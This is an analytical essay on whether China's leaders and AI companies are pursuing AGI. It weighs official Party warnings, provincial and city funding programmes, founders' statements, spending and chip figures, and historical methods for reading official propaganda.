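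A warning from someone who speaks for China's leaders can therefore support the claim that they think AGI is near. It is poor evidence that they want AGI, and it is barely relevant to whether they prioritize AGI or whether China is racing to build it first. If Beijing acted on Zeng's advice, the warnings would be evidence against a race.

The distinction between general AI and superintelligence also complicates the argument. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Zeng treats general AI as a useful tool and saves the gravest warnings for superintelligence. A leadership that shared Zeng's view could promote general AI in its plans and let its press warn of extinction without contradiction.

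### Other reasons to issue a warning

Diplomacy is a strong alternative explanation for the *Qiushi* article. Beijing wants a larger role in setting global rules for AI, and the new World AI Cooperation Organization is based in Shanghai. A danger that no country can manage alone strengthens the case for such bodies. It also helps Qing Yuan condemn export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries as obstacles to safety.

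The timing also fits. Washington and Beijing had agreed on 26 September to set up an AI dialogue, with a session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, so an issue was due just before the Trump-Xi meeting anyway. Qing Yuan's advice to begin with disaster relief and public health would also be an odd way to open talks about AI that might escape control.

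CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that when Trump began using "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to this. That polite response to an American term is not evidence that China forecasts superintelligence.

Much of the language of existential risk comes from abroad. Rong and Hu rely on Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Yang Qingfeng's *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) discusses "scientist AI" and "superalignment", two Western proposals for making very capable systems safe. Hinton gave his warning in person at the 2025 World AI Conference. Dong's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) describes scientists and policymakers from several countries nodding gravely, and argues that the apparent consensus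 hides a profound paradox.

Borrowed words can express sincere beliefs, as they do when Chinese physicists use concepts that foreigners invented. Borrowing explains why Qing Yuan used the term "intelligence explosion" rather than a more Chinese one, but not why *Qiushi*'s editors chose to publish the idea.

The Party also has its own reasons to emphasise control. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French review Le Grand Continent, presents it as evidence that the Party worries above all about keeping control of the political process. Warnings that AI may escape human constraints help justify monitoring and emergency powers. But the Party can justify those measures by citing deepfakes and cyberattacks, as Qing Yuan does in the same paragraph, so it does not need to invoke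 human extinction.

Diplomacy probably explains more of the *Qiushi* article than the other two explanations do, because the whole text is about cooperation between states. All three are compatible with real concern about AGI, since an official who worried about it would have good reason to want both international rules and domestic controls.

### What Chinese and foreign readers get

The strongest warnings appeared in Chinese, in publications that officials and soldiers read. If the warnings were mainly a diplomatic performance, the strongest would probably have appeared in material for foreigners. *Qiushi* and *PLA Daily* are unlikely places to address a message to Washington alone, although Chinese editors know that foreign analysts read both.

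Ordinary Chinese readers can find such warnings too. In September 2026 the tabloid *Global Times* relayed an Axios report in which three researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The website of *Guangming Daily*, another Party newspaper, reposted the story, and Cowhig (2026) translated it in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The headline attributed the "doomsday warning" to an American researcher, so Chinese readers could take it as news about the United States.

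Popular coverage of Xi's speech was much more cheerful. *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), an explainer from the state broadcaster CCTV, opens with the question of how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. CCTV answers with Xi's description of AI as a new engine of economic growth, then adds two more of his images: AI development as a symphony that no country should play solo, and AI as a "thousand-li horse", a legendary fast horse that must run steadily as well as quickly. The explainer describes laws and ethical rules as the horse's reins, but does not raise the possibility that AI could endanger the people who control it.

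The two versions of the Zeng interview differ mostly in presentation. *People's Daily* used a neutral headline, and Peng opened by contrasting people's enthusiasm for general AI with how they talk about superintelligence. Five weeks later *China Daily*, which is written for foreign readers, ran the interview with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", a clearer call for restraint than the *People's Daily* headline, and a note that the views might not be the newspaper's own.

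## What ministries, provinces and companies have funded and built

Building a computing centre or a research institute takes money that officials could have spent on something else, whereas printing a warning in *Qiushi* costs the Party almost nothing. Since 2020 several ministries, provinces and cities have launched programmes in the name of general AI. Most of what they have funded is more modest than the name suggests, but an institute in Beijing and a related programme in Wuhan seem to be trying to build AGI.

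### Ministry and local programmes

In one funding round, the industry ministry listed general AI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. According to ChinaTalk, the general AI projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) by 2025, enough to fill 128 ordinary eight-chip servers. By then, American companies were building clusters of about 100,000 GPUs. A team could not rival OpenAI with 1,024 GPUs, but it could train a modest model and learn to make the hardware work together, which is worth funding if the purpose is to give Chinese engineers practice.

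According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing's municipal government issued measures in May 2023 in which it planned to pool computing power from several cloud providers, build open datasets for training, and fund research on large-model algorithms. It also wanted platforms for evaluating general AI, and operating systems and compilers for large models. Both a laboratory pursuing AGI and a company making a hospital chatbot would want all of this, and the measures also cover uses in medicine, finance, government and self-driving cars. Jamestown emphasises the research, while ChinaTalk's Skeptic emphasises the applications. Neither gives a budget, which would help show whether the city took research or applications more seriously.

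Anhui, an inland province in eastern China, has a three-year action plan for general AI that covers 2023 to 2025. The best-documented activity under it is a contest in the city of Wuhu, which the provincial government hosted with a national computing society. More than 300 project teams took part. Winners could get financing, publicity and, in some cases, subsidies worth millions of dollars. The subsidies were for projects that settled in Anhui, so the province was largely paying to attract new businesses. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest a few days earlier in the city of Ulanqab, which drew over 120 companies. Ulanqab has a large data-centre industry that needs customers, so it has an obvious interest in attracting AI companies of any kind.

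Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is more clearly about research. It named five branches of general AI: embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. This indicates that officials in Shanghai took general AI to mean more than large language models. The notice's title suggests that it used a common procedure in which the government publishes technical problems and teams compete to solve them. If so, the money probably went to several separate projects rather than one large system. Jamestown, which sees a comprehensive AGI agenda in the notice, gives no sum and names no winning team.

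### Why officials borrow a favoured phrase

Yuen Yuen Ang's distinction between clear and ambiguous directives helps to explain why such different projects carry the same label. Officials cannot meet a clear directive, such as the cap on water use, by renaming an unrelated project. The Politburo's instruction to attach importance to general AI is ambiguous, so officials have to show some response but can largely decide what counts as one. The easiest response is to describe a project the city wanted anyway, such as a data centre or a traffic-control system, as general AI. The new name may also make the project eligible for funds or please a superior.

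Ang did not study AI labels, so this is an inference from how the directives work. Officials may also be sincere in using the label, because the Chinese term can mean general-purpose AI, and a hospital chatbot built on a large language model arguably fits that meaning.

Some researchers do the opposite and put an applied label on frontier work. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI-oriented research through creative readings of the AI Plus policy. In September 2025, for example, the Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute says the system discovered over 100 new neural-network architectures in two days. This is close to what American laboratories call self-improvement, but the institute presented it in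 terms of "agentic capability" and the state's adoption targets. A search for programmes with "general AI" in the title would find Anhui's contest but miss the Shanghai research.

### The Beijing institute and the Wuhan programme

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the strongest institutional evidence for the frontier reading. The municipal government and the science and education ministries support the institute, which works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, gave up a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles. The slogan "small data, big tasks" sums up the institute's disagreement with the developers of ChatGPT, who trained very large models on huge amounts of text. Zhu wants an AI that starts with a set of values, which give it reasons to explore, and then learns by acting in a real or simulated world, an approach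 researchers call embodiment.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces these ideas to a high-tech zone in Wuhan, a city of heavy industry and universities in central China. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a general AI platform there. Its immediate purpose was to bring AI into local industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute in the zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

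The simulator is a virtual society of millions of people. Its developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services, let simulated people interact in a three-dimensional model of their surroundings, and use the results to forecast the effects of policies. Zhu has mentioned monitoring population flows as one use. By October 2024 the simulator was at version 1.0. According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers expect AGI to emerge from a feedback cycle in which the AI helps to run the city, learns from what happens, and gets better at running it.

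If they are right, putting AI to work in factories and offices is itself AGI research, and the applied and frontier readings partly describe the same activity. But the theory is convenient for a city that wants both applications and AGI, because almost any new use of AI can then pass for progress towards AGI.

Hannas and colleagues worked mainly from Chinese documents, including city notices, local newspapers, institutes' websites and research-funding guides. These can show that the institutes exist, who runs them, who their partners are and what the institutes' stated goals are. They also show some national involvement. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of science, published a guide to AGI projects for 2025, with a section on humanlike learning. The guide is better evidence of state interest than a provincial contest, because the foundation has no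 local industry to promote.

The method reveals much less about scale. The study contains no budget for the two Wuhan institutes or the simulator. The only large grant total in its notes comes from a *Newsweek* headline about the $30 million that US agencies gave Zhu before he moved to Beijing.

The study reports that Wuhan's main AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) in September 2024. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual for AI centres, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match it on paper. All the city's computing networks together were to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, equivalent to about 30,000 such chips. The total is respectable, but many centres and hundreds of companies share it. Limited computing power does not refute a theory meant to work with little data, though nobody has yet shown that the theory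 works.

Some of the study's inferences go beyond what its documents support. The authors quote a passage from the foundation's guide as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the passage is about simulating physical environments realistically and doesn't mention Wuhan or society. They interpret the slogan "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country" as a plan to spread AGI across China, but Chinese institutions of all kinds use this formula. In a single sentence, they also translate 通用人工智能 as "General Artificial Intelligence" in the platform's name and as "AGI" in its purpose. So Wuhan is good evidence that state bodies pay people to pursue AGI, but weak evidence that China's leaders have made this work a priority.

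### What companies say they are building

Company founders tend to be blunter about AGI than officials. In statements that ChinaTalk collected in early 2025, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), spoke of planning for AGI on the basis of large models and aiming to lead the world. Alibaba's Eddie Wu argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of global GDP. Robin Li of Baidu was an exception, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

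Some of this is marketing. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai with a running joke about being "all about bubbles". Qian also advises anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they are asking about.

A 42-page transcript of a meeting with investors, leaked in July 2026, gave a fuller picture of Liang's views. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, found that software had transcribed a recording dated 20 May and that AI had then tidied the text, without separating the speakers. The transcript carries a warning about errors in names and numbers. No audio was public, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript. However, 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a report for a Chinese business daily, wrote that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the meeting and said the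 contents were genuine. DeepSeek also suspended its second funding round after the leak, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, which suggests it took the leak seriously. The general argument is therefore probably Liang's, although individual figures may be wrong.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on what he called the main line to AGI, and leaves out video generation and 3D because they have little to do with intelligence. He described consumer and business products as by-products. He said AI advances in steps, from chain-of-thought reasoning in 2025 to agents in 2026 and then to models that keep learning after their release. Such a model would be able to develop its own successor, which Liang called a singularity. He put robots at the end of the sequence.

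Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, contrasts this pursuit of an ultimate goal with the usual appetite for short-term gains. Liang had some reason to impress the investors, since they had money to give, but telling them that a full turn to commercial business was very far off is an unusual way to do it.

Liang expects software to reach AGI first, whereas the researchers in Wuhan expect AGI to come from contact with the physical world. Qian finds that Chinese researchers increasingly favour the embodied route, with DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, among the exceptions. A state that funded only embodied AI would be backing a different theory of how to reach AGI from DeepSeek's.

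### Talk of self-improving AI

In 2026 Chinese developers began to speak openly about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. In March Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's models, said at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026) notes in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that major policymakers were in the room. In September researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a report on the subject, summarised in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie has since called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight.

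Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) in September 2026 and assigned 60 per cent of it to AI self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). The company plans to train its next model in environments that the previous one built, on data that models generate and check.

Its first published result is narrower. Zhipu used its GLM-5.3-Flash model to improve the software that serves the company's models to users on more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators (chips specialised for AI). Throughput tripled in under two weeks, according to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). The engineers found that the model got stuck mainly because messages such as "throughput fell by 20 per cent" did not identify the cause, and rarely because it could not write code. So they built quick, lightweight tests that tied each problem to a particular piece of code. In one case, the model traced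 a delay to a software lock that the system never released, and fixing it cut the overhead of moving data between machines from over 30 per cent to under 1 per cent.

People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every risky change, and Tang said that Zhipu remained far from recursive self-improvement. 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October 2026 survey of such projects, also concluded that no Chinese company dares let AI alter a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), but that all of them are using AI to improve the systems used to build models. This is real engineering progress, and it would be useful even to a company with no interest in AGI. MiniMax, which many in the Chinese industry see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code.

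### How close Chinese models are

Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier to make these ambitions credible. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", put the lag of downloadable models at six to seven months.

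Chinese founders have been gloomier. Early in the year, Tang said the gap with American models "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. Liang puts China 12 to 18 months behind in the leaked transcript excerpted in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The difference may partly reflect progress since May. It probably also reflects what each person was measuring, because a benchmark compares finished products, while a founder also worries about the resources for the next one.

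A short lag is poor evidence that Chinese companies want to reach AGI first, because a company can stay three months behind indefinitely without planning to overtake. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks these companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, but that they also see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*).

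### From company ambition to state intent

None of this is direct evidence of what the Party wants. DeepSeek chose AGI as its goal before the leadership paid the company much attention. Its parent, a hedge fund, funded its early work, and according to Liang, DeepSeek built all of its own computing clusters. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in the same collection as Chorzempa, says AI is now the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as an aid to a huge range of industries. In his view, the leaders, unlike many Americans, do not judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer. Chorzempa and Sheehan can both be right, because Chorzempa is talking about companies and Sheehan about politicians.

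State money, approvals or orders could connect companies' AGI work to the state's aims. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, according to ChinaTalk. But a government fund may buy shares in an AI company for the returns or the jobs. The investment would be stronger evidence of state interest in AGI if it came with a condition, such as requiring the company to use the money to train a frontier model.

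Approvals have mostly concerned products. Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for permission to release it publicly. The wait shows that the state was willing to delay deployment for the sake of control, but it did not stop Baidu from doing research. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 regulators were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would show that the government considers the models strategically valuable, but it would not reveal a plan for AGI, because the government might also restrict access to a battery design.

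There is no public sign that anyone told DeepSeek to pursue AGI or gave it chips to do so. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. But ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that hardware companies got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's work report afterwards promoted applications. Liang complained to investors that China has too many companies building foundation models and that this scatters resources. A government determined to reach AGI quickly would have a strong motive to merge these companies or choose among them, but so far the government has done neither.

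### Money and chips

The state's own spending on AI research looks small beside the companies' plans. ChinaTalk puts the cost of the government's AI "megaproject" at $300 million, which went to dozens of small research projects. In January 2025, the Bank of China promised a much larger sum, 1 trillion yuan, in loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing for the entire AI industry, from chips to robotics and new materials. Borrowers will have to repay much of that.

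The American figures in the table are planned capital spending for 2026, as reported in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). They cover everything each company builds, including Amazon's warehouses. The Alibaba plan dates from February 2025.

| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government "megaproject" | $300 million in total | Dozens of research projects |
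| Bank of China | $28 billion a year for five years | Financing for the whole AI industry |
| Alibaba | $17.5 billion a year for three years | Cloud and AI hardware |
| Zhipu | Nearly $5 billion, raised once | 60 per cent for self-improvement |
| Amazon | About $220 billion in 2026 | All capital spending |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion in 2026 | All capital spending |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion in 2026 | All capital spending |
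| Meta | Up to $145 billion in 2026 | All capital spending |

Amazon alone plans to spend more than twelve times as much in a year as Alibaba promised, and the four American companies together plan to spend up to $740 billion. This money is private. Washington has no AGI budget on that scale, yet American companies are pursuing AGI, which complicates the usual argument that China cannot be serious about AGI because it has no state AGI budget. The absence of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" is evidence against a state-led crash programme, but a government could also be content to let private companies pursue AGI.

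Chip counts show a similar gap. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what the Americans it is chasing have. To train a model as large as the biggest foreign ones, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips, not counting any used for research. Liang mentions having 50 billion (presumably yuan) to spend, but even that would not be enough.

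Zhipu's cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators is comparable to the American clusters of early 2025 only in its number of chips. Zhipu uses it to answer users' requests, which is easier to divide among many chips than training is. Tang also described tight memory, slow connections between chips, missing software, and documentation so poor that engineers often had to guess. Because of these problems, 100,000 Chinese accelerators do much less work than the same number of the latest American chips.

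### Constraint or preference

If China's leaders wanted AGI but could not get enough advanced chips, they would probably promote efficient models, pool their computing power, build up a domestic chip industry and put existing AI to use in the meantime. They would do much the same if they cared only about applications. Observing this behaviour therefore does not help us choose between the two readings, a difficulty economists call an identification problem.

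Experts disagree about which explanation to prefer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI both to limited access to computing power and capital and to Beijing's own priorities. An essay in American Affairs warns Americans against assuming that China is settling for less than the frontier, and suggests that the state may sincerely have judged that the long-term benefits of AI will come from spreading it widely. These accounts are all plausible, and we cannot tell from an applied policy alone which is right.

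DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said that only a shortage of computing power stops the company from training larger models, and that it sets the size of each model by the resources it has. DeepSeek's low costs, which look like a choice to make AI cheap and widely available, are partly a way to train larger models, since a more efficient design allows a larger model on the same chips. But Liang also said that his colleagues care about cost because they are ordinary people who know what it is like to pay. So even with the founder's explanation, it is hard to separate the company's preferences from its constraints.

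Qian suggests that limited computing power may also have shaped which route to AGI Chinese companies prefer. A company that cannot win through computing power has an incentive to believe in a theory of AGI that relies less on it, such as one based on robots and factories, where China is strong, and it may come to believe that theory sincerely. If so, asking what Chinese developers would do with unlimited chips may not reveal a hidden "true" goal, because their ideas about AGI formed when chips were scarce.

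Before October 2022, when the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced AI chips, Chinese buyers could get the best hardware. Yet, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, Beijing's priorities were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. This suggests that the applied emphasis began before the chip shortage. However, ChatGPT had not been released yet, and hardly any government was spending heavily on AGI. These priorities date from a time when AGI seemed remote, and they may have changed since.

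The other way is to ask how China has divided the chips it has. The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but says they went to many smaller centres that were often underused. If so, the shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because leaders who put AGI first could have concentrated the available chips. The Believer replies that China would build such clusters if it had the right chips, and Tang's account of the trouble with domestic accelerators partly supports this. Many of the chips also belong to companies and local governments, which would not give them up willingly. Still, the scattering of the chips is the best evidence in this spending that AGI has not been Beijing's first priority. It does not show whether the leaders would want AGI if it took fewer resources, or what they would do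 if good chips became plentiful.

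## How well readings of official texts have predicted action

Spending shows what Beijing has done so far, but analysts still rely on official texts to judge what its leaders intend next. Analysts can rarely check their readings of a closed government, and most of the exceptions come from wars and crises.

### Nazi broadcasts checked against German records

During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German radio and newspapers to work out what the Nazi leadership was planning. Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, later compared their inferences with German war documents and published the results in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), which includes 20 case studies.

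Early analysts hoped to find a fixed rule, with a certain pattern in propaganda broadcasts always preceding a certain kind of action. George (1956), in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*, describes a more indirect method. The analyst asks what plan or expectation would explain why a propagandist chose these words at this moment, then considers whether the propagandist would have used the same words under a different plan. Historians reason in much the same way when they explain why something happened.

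The best-known success was Britain's analysis of German propaganda in 1943, when German propagandists were promising retaliation for Allied bombing. The British had spotted what looked like missile launch sites in northern France, but the missiles took so long to arrive that some senior Allied officers suspected a hoax. According to *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a CIA review of George's book, British analysts assumed that German propagandists would not deliberately deceive their own people about an increase in German power, so they concluded that the weapon was real. They also reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not promise retaliation too long before he could deliver it, and assumed he would risk three months at most. They then used small shifts in the promises to estimate when the German leaders expected to be ready.

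Goebbels's diary partly confirmed the analysis. In September 1943 he recorded Hitler telling him that British raids had set back preparations by four to eight weeks.

FCC analysts did less well on the missiles but better on the eastern front, where they inferred that Germany was not planning a major offensive for 1943. That May, officials in Washington expected an attack on a "monstrous" scale. In March, Hitler had ordered his forces only to take the initiative in certain sectors. Although he attacked at Kursk in July, Germany launched nothing comparable to its offensives of the previous two summers.

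The FCC's analysts missed the German leaders' concern about an Allied landing in North Africa. Unlike their British colleagues, they had no instructions to look for it, and kept searching for signs that Germany expected an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

George's examples suggest which actions propaganda is most likely to reveal. Leaders have to prepare the public for an action that would shock people, such as using a weapon considered immoral. They have less need to prepare the public for good news, such as a powerful new weapon that offends nobody, and they have a reason not to mention a plan they doubt will succeed. The absence of preparation is therefore informative only about shocking actions. FCC analysts seem to have used this reasoning to judge whether Germany would copy Japan in executing captured Allied airmen. Goebbels's diary confirms that Hitler did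 not intend to do so and that the German press was not to suggest it.

George confirmed many of the analysts' inferences, but could score only those that the surviving records covered. Some of the confirmation is weak. For example, German broadcasts to Brazil changed in tone before U-boats torpedoed five Brazilian ships on 15 August 1942, and Hitler had authorised an attack in Brazilian waters that May, but George found only indirect evidence that the broadcasters knew about the plan. George concludes that propaganda analysis can be an objective tool for certain kinds of inference, and that analysts could improve it.

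American analysts soon applied the method to China. *Propanal*, a US Army thesis (Terrazas 2021), describes an estimate of Chinese troop numbers in North Korea from 1 November 1950, about two weeks after the troops entered. Analysts at the CIA's broadcast-monitoring service, relying only on an unusual propaganda campaign in China, estimated at least 100,000 and possibly many times more. This was much closer to the truth than other intelligence agencies' estimate of 18,000 "volunteers".

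Despite these successes, another CIA office thought propaganda analysts should only describe the propaganda, and called further conclusions "dangerous" and "hazardous". The monitoring service itself began to print a warning that readers should test inferences drawn solely from propaganda against other evidence.

### Chinese warnings before the use of force

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) is the closest equivalent to George's study for China. It compares Beijing's public warnings with its use of military force. Miller, the former CIA analyst, defends this way of reading official media, so the study is partly a practitioner's account.

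Godwin and Miller found that Beijing escalates a complaint by having higher-ranking officials and more authoritative outlets voice it, and by making the wording more threatening. At the mildest level, Beijing says its opponent is "playing with fire". Next, it says that China has "exercised the greatest restraint and forbearance", which the opponent should not mistake for weakness, and then that "China's forbearance has limits". Near the top of the scale, it warns, "Do not complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance", and after that it says China is "forced to counterattack".

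The border crisis with Vietnam followed this ladder closely. In July 1978 local officials in southern China protested about border incidents. *People's Daily* published its first authoritative comment on 4 September. On 7 November the foreign ministry first used the phrase about restraint and forbearance. Three days later, just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, a *People's Daily* editorial asked "How far will you go?" On 25 December, as Vietnam invaded Cambodia, another editorial told Hanoi not to complain later that it had not been warned. China attacked on 17 February 1979, 54 days after that editorial.

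Godwin and Miller think the November editorial showed that Beijing was prepared to use force and the December one showed that it had decided to. They support this with later statements by China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, about teaching Vietnam a lesson. Their reading is reasonable, but they already knew that China had attacked Vietnam, and they had no minutes of the leadership's meetings to compare with the editorials.

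They describe the same kind of signalling in at least nine crises.

| Crisis | Warnings | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | An early, rudimentary form of the ladder | Entered the war |
| India, 1961–62 | Protests and press comment for over a year | Attacked in October 1962 |
| US war in Vietnam, 1965–68 | Ladder used as American forces intervened | Sent troops to North Vietnam but did not go to war with the US |
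| Soviet border, 1968–69 | Sharp escalation | Used force |
| Vietnam, 1978–79 | From local protests to a government statement | Attacked in February 1979 |
| Taiwan, 1991 | Restrained, with no threat of force | No force |
| Taiwan, 1995–96 | High-level, aimed first at Washington | Missile tests and exercises |
| Taiwan, 1999 | The sharpest since the Cold War | No attack |
| Taiwan, 2003–04 | Low-level, rising before a referendum | No force |

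China went on to fight in four of the nine cases, so an analyst who predicted war whenever the warnings began would have been wrong more often than right. The sharpest recent warnings, in 1999, did not lead to fighting. They faded after President Clinton reaffirmed American policy and Taiwan's bid for a United Nations seat failed. Godwin and Miller regard some of the peaceful outcomes as successful deterrence. They may be right, but the record would look the same if China had been bluffing.

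The warnings are therefore better evidence that Beijing may use force than that it will. A lack of warnings may also be reassuring, since China warned its opponent before each of the four conflicts. But Godwin and Miller say only that "many" uses of force followed this pattern, and they expect it mainly when Beijing sees a serious threat to something it values highly.

They also caution against searching for the phrases alone. Minor commentators constantly tell foreigners not to play with fire, and the warning carries much weight only when it comes from an authoritative source. Formats also change. *People's Daily* articles signed "Observer" carried great authority in the 1960s, disappeared, and then returned in August 1999 at the height of the Taiwan crisis. An analyst who had started work in the 1980s could easily have missed what the by-line meant.

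### Why threats are easier to read than technology policy

A threat works only if the other side understands it, so Beijing has good reason to keep its warnings consistent and make sure foreign governments notice them. It has no such reason to make the general AI clause in the five-year plan clear to foreigners, because the clause is for Chinese officials. Vagueness may also suit the drafters, since a vague clause is less likely to provoke new export controls.

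By late 1978 an attentive reader could also compare Beijing's words about Vietnam with what it had said before fighting in Korea and India. Readers of the phrase "explore development paths for general AI" have no such earlier cases to compare it with. A reading of the AI plan is also harder to test than a prediction of war, because an invasion happens on a particular day, while a laboratory can work towards AGI for ten years without doing anything that would prove the reading right or wrong.

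Numerical targets, such as the one for AI adoption, are an exception, because analysts need to infer little about what Beijing wants. Goals that the drafters left undefined, such as general AI, are harder to interpret.

### Computer methods

Computers can process far more documents than people can, and can do so without any information about which answer the analyst hopes for. Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong used this in their Policy Change Index (2018), which is based on the idea that editors put what matters most to the Party on the front page of *People's Daily*. They train a model on five years of articles to predict from the text which ones appeared on the front page, then test it on articles from the next quarter. If the model does noticeably worse, the editors have presumably changed their view of what belongs on the front page, and the index rises.

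Chan and Zhong calculated the index back to 1951 and found that it rose around major turning points, including the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978. These matches are encouraging, although matching peaks to famous events afterwards is easier than predicting the next one. For AI, the main drawback is that the index is a single number for the entire newspaper. A rise does not show which subject changed, so someone still has to read the articles the model misplaced. A change in attitude to AGI would probably be too small to register.

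Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu studied individual policies in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (2025). They used large language models to find documents on industrial policy among about three million central, provincial and municipal documents from 2000 to 2022, and to record the industry, aims, policy tools and tone of each. They refined the results through further rounds of extraction and checking. They then linked them to data on firms, and found signs of overcapacity and of support going to inefficient locations. Their method could show which cities backed AI and with what tools, but their documents end in 2022, a few months before the Politburo first promoted general AI.

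*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) is the study most relevant to AI. It compares whole paragraphs, whereas co-author Yuen Yuen Ang's study of clear and ambiguous directives used keywords. The researchers first check whether an earlier and a later directive concern the same policy. If so, they assess whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one.

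Experts labelled 1,000 such pairs. To test the labels' reliability, two experts independently coded 119 of the pairs and agreed on about 76 per cent. After allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.53, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They had most trouble with the direction of change. In the 20 cases where both thought the later directive continued, broadened or narrowed the policy, they chose the same one only seven times.

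Leading commercial models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 0.3 against the expert labels. A much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.52 after training on those labels, about as high as the experts' agreement with each other. Newer models may need less training. But if trained people often disagree about whether a policy has become broader or narrower, a better model cannot show who is right.

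Chang and colleagues then applied the trained model to Chinese AI policy from 1980 to 2024. In the Xi era they found 1,147 cases in which policy broadened, 86 in which it narrowed and 18 in which it reversed. Policy changed direction in 9.7 per cent of pairs of national directives, compared with 1.6 per cent of provincial pairs. Provincial directives mostly continued existing policy. This supports the view that a provincial document is usually evidence of implementation and seldom of new thinking.

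The paper concludes that China's AI policy has not simply become tighter, contrary to many Western accounts. Its definitions weaken this conclusion, because it counts new obligations and stricter rules as broadening a policy, and relaxed rules as narrowing it. An unknown share of the 1,147 cases could therefore be new controls on AI. Anhui and Beijing, which both have programmes for general AI, changed direction unusually often, but the totals cover AI policy of every kind and do not show whether general AI played a part.

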